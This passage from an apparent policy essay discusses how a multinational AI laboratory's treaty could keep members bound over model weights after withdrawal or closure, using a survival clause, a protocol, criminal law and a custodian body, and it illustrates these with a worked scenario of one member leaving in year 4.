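The founders could put these duties in a survival clause in the main treaty. Every member would accept them on joining, so a departing state could not delay them by refusing to negotiate. The clause would have to cover both withdrawal and termination, because one member may leave years before the laboratory closes. It would also have to preserve any committee or inspection body that the duties depend on, which the negotiators of the British–Euratom agreement overlooked.

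A separate protocol would take longer to negotiate, but it could have its own members, budget and duration, and could continue after the main treaty ended. However, a state might join the laboratory and never ratify the protocol, or leave both at once. To prevent this, the founders could withhold weights and unpublished methods until a state had ratified the protocol. The protocol could also bar withdrawal while a state still owed any duty with an end date, and keep the bans on certain uses in force after that.

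National criminal law can reach an engineer who sells a copy of the weights, which neither text can do alone. It also stays in force if the treaty ends, until the legislature changes it. But a government can repeal the law or decline to prosecute, and a statute against private theft would not stop the government from misusing the weights. The statute would also need exceptions for whistleblowers, or prosecutors could use it to hide the findings that the treaty was supposed to bring out.

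The protocol, with a duty to pass matching criminal laws, is probably the best main instrument. A short survival clause in the founding treaty would be a useful backup in case someone challenged the protocol. Close allies in a hurry might reasonably settle for the clause and the criminal laws.

### Who holds the duties after the laboratory closes

Members should owe their duties directly to one another from the beginning, because if they owed them only to the laboratory, its closure could leave nobody to enforce them. That solves the legal problem, but somebody still has to receive reports, decide whether a public model matches the laboratory's, organise inspections and guard the preserved copy.

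An existing organisation could take over the laboratory's remaining duties. When the European Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired in 2002, the European Community, which had the same members, took over its assets. A joint AI laboratory has no equally obvious successor, and an outside organisation would have to agree to the work and have staff able to do it.

One former member could act as custodian more cheaply, but it would then hold the only preserved copy and strongly influence when its rivals' duties ended. Euratom kept rights over some plutonium in Britain after British withdrawal, but Euratom was an organisation with its own institutions. The other former members would find it much harder to accept one state having similar powers.

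The best custodian is probably a small body created by the protocol. Intelsat is a precedent, because governments kept a small intergovernmental organisation after privatisation to hold the new company to its public-service duties. An AI custodian would need a few technical staff, a register of covered models and the states that received them, and the right to hire inspectors. An independent panel should decide whether a public model matches a covered one. If the former members decided this by consensus, any of them could prolong another's duties by withholding its vote, as India and the United States can under their agreement.

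The treaty should transfer ownership of the laboratory's remaining weights to this body and let it use them only for its listed tasks. Otherwise the former members could quarrel over the weights, much as Britain and Euratom might have quarrelled over fissile material. The members should also pay into a fund while the laboratory is open, since a state that has left will be reluctant to pay. Anthropic faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It says it will try to preserve its weights even if the company ceases to exist, but it has not said who would preserve them.

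### One member leaves in year 4

Suppose A, B and C found a laboratory at the start of year 1. A year later, it finishes Model 1 at a cost of $900 million. The three share the cost equally, and each receives a copy of the model. A fine-tunes its copy for its health service. At the start of year 3, A gives twelve months' notice.

| Time | Event | Under the proposed terms | Under Article 70 alone |
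|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year 3 | A gives notice | Deliveries to A stop, and so do its payments for new training | A can claim new models for another year and must keep paying |
| Middle of year 3 | The laboratory finishes Model 2 | Only B and C receive it | A can claim a copy too |
| Start of year 4 | A leaves | A chooses between deletion and continuing duties | A owes overdue payments, and its duties over the weights are in dispute |
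| Middle of year 5 | A public model matches Model 1 | A's duties over Model 1 and the health model end, except the barred uses | No effect |
| Start of year 6 | The laboratory closes | The custodian takes over, and B and C remain bound over Model 2 | B and C are released from further performance too |
| Start of year 7 | Three years have passed since A left | A's secrecy duty over ordinary methods ends | Still in dispute |

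At the start of year 4, A must either delete both Model 1 and its health model or remain bound by its obligations for both, because keeping the health model alone would in effect keep Model 1. A keeps both. The auditors inspect the two sites where A runs them, and the custodian records the hash of each declared file.

The treaty could offer A a refund for deleting its copy of Model 1. If training costs fall threefold each year, an equally good model would cost about $100 million to train by then, so a refund of A's third would be about $33 million. That is far less than the $300 million A paid, and perhaps less than the cost of rebuilding its health service's software. A larger refund would be a stronger incentive to delete, but it would also reward a state that claimed the money and secretly kept a copy.

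If the laboratory had also divided its own encrypted copy among the three members, with any two able to open it, B could join A after A's departure and open the copy without C. To prevent this, B and C should encrypt the copy under a new key when A leaves and destroy their old parts, which would make A's part useless.

Midway through year 5, the independent panel finds that a company has published a model that matches Model 1 on every dangerous skill the panel tests. Neither B nor C still runs anything built on Model 1, so there is no reason for an extension. A may now share or publish its health model, though patient privacy law might still prevent it.

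When the laboratory closes, B wants to keep Model 2, while C wants both of them to delete it because B has more chips and could do more with it. Under the proposed terms, C cannot force B to delete a model it lawfully holds, but C can insist that B keep the model secure, submit to audits and share it with nobody until a public model matches it. The custodian keeps its own encrypted copy. C may find this unsatisfactory, but it would have had to ask for stricter terms before the laboratory opened.

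In year 7, thieves copy Model 2 from one of C's data centres. C has 36 hours to warn A, B and the custodian. A never had Model 2 and left three years earlier, but the thieves could still use the model against A's hospitals.
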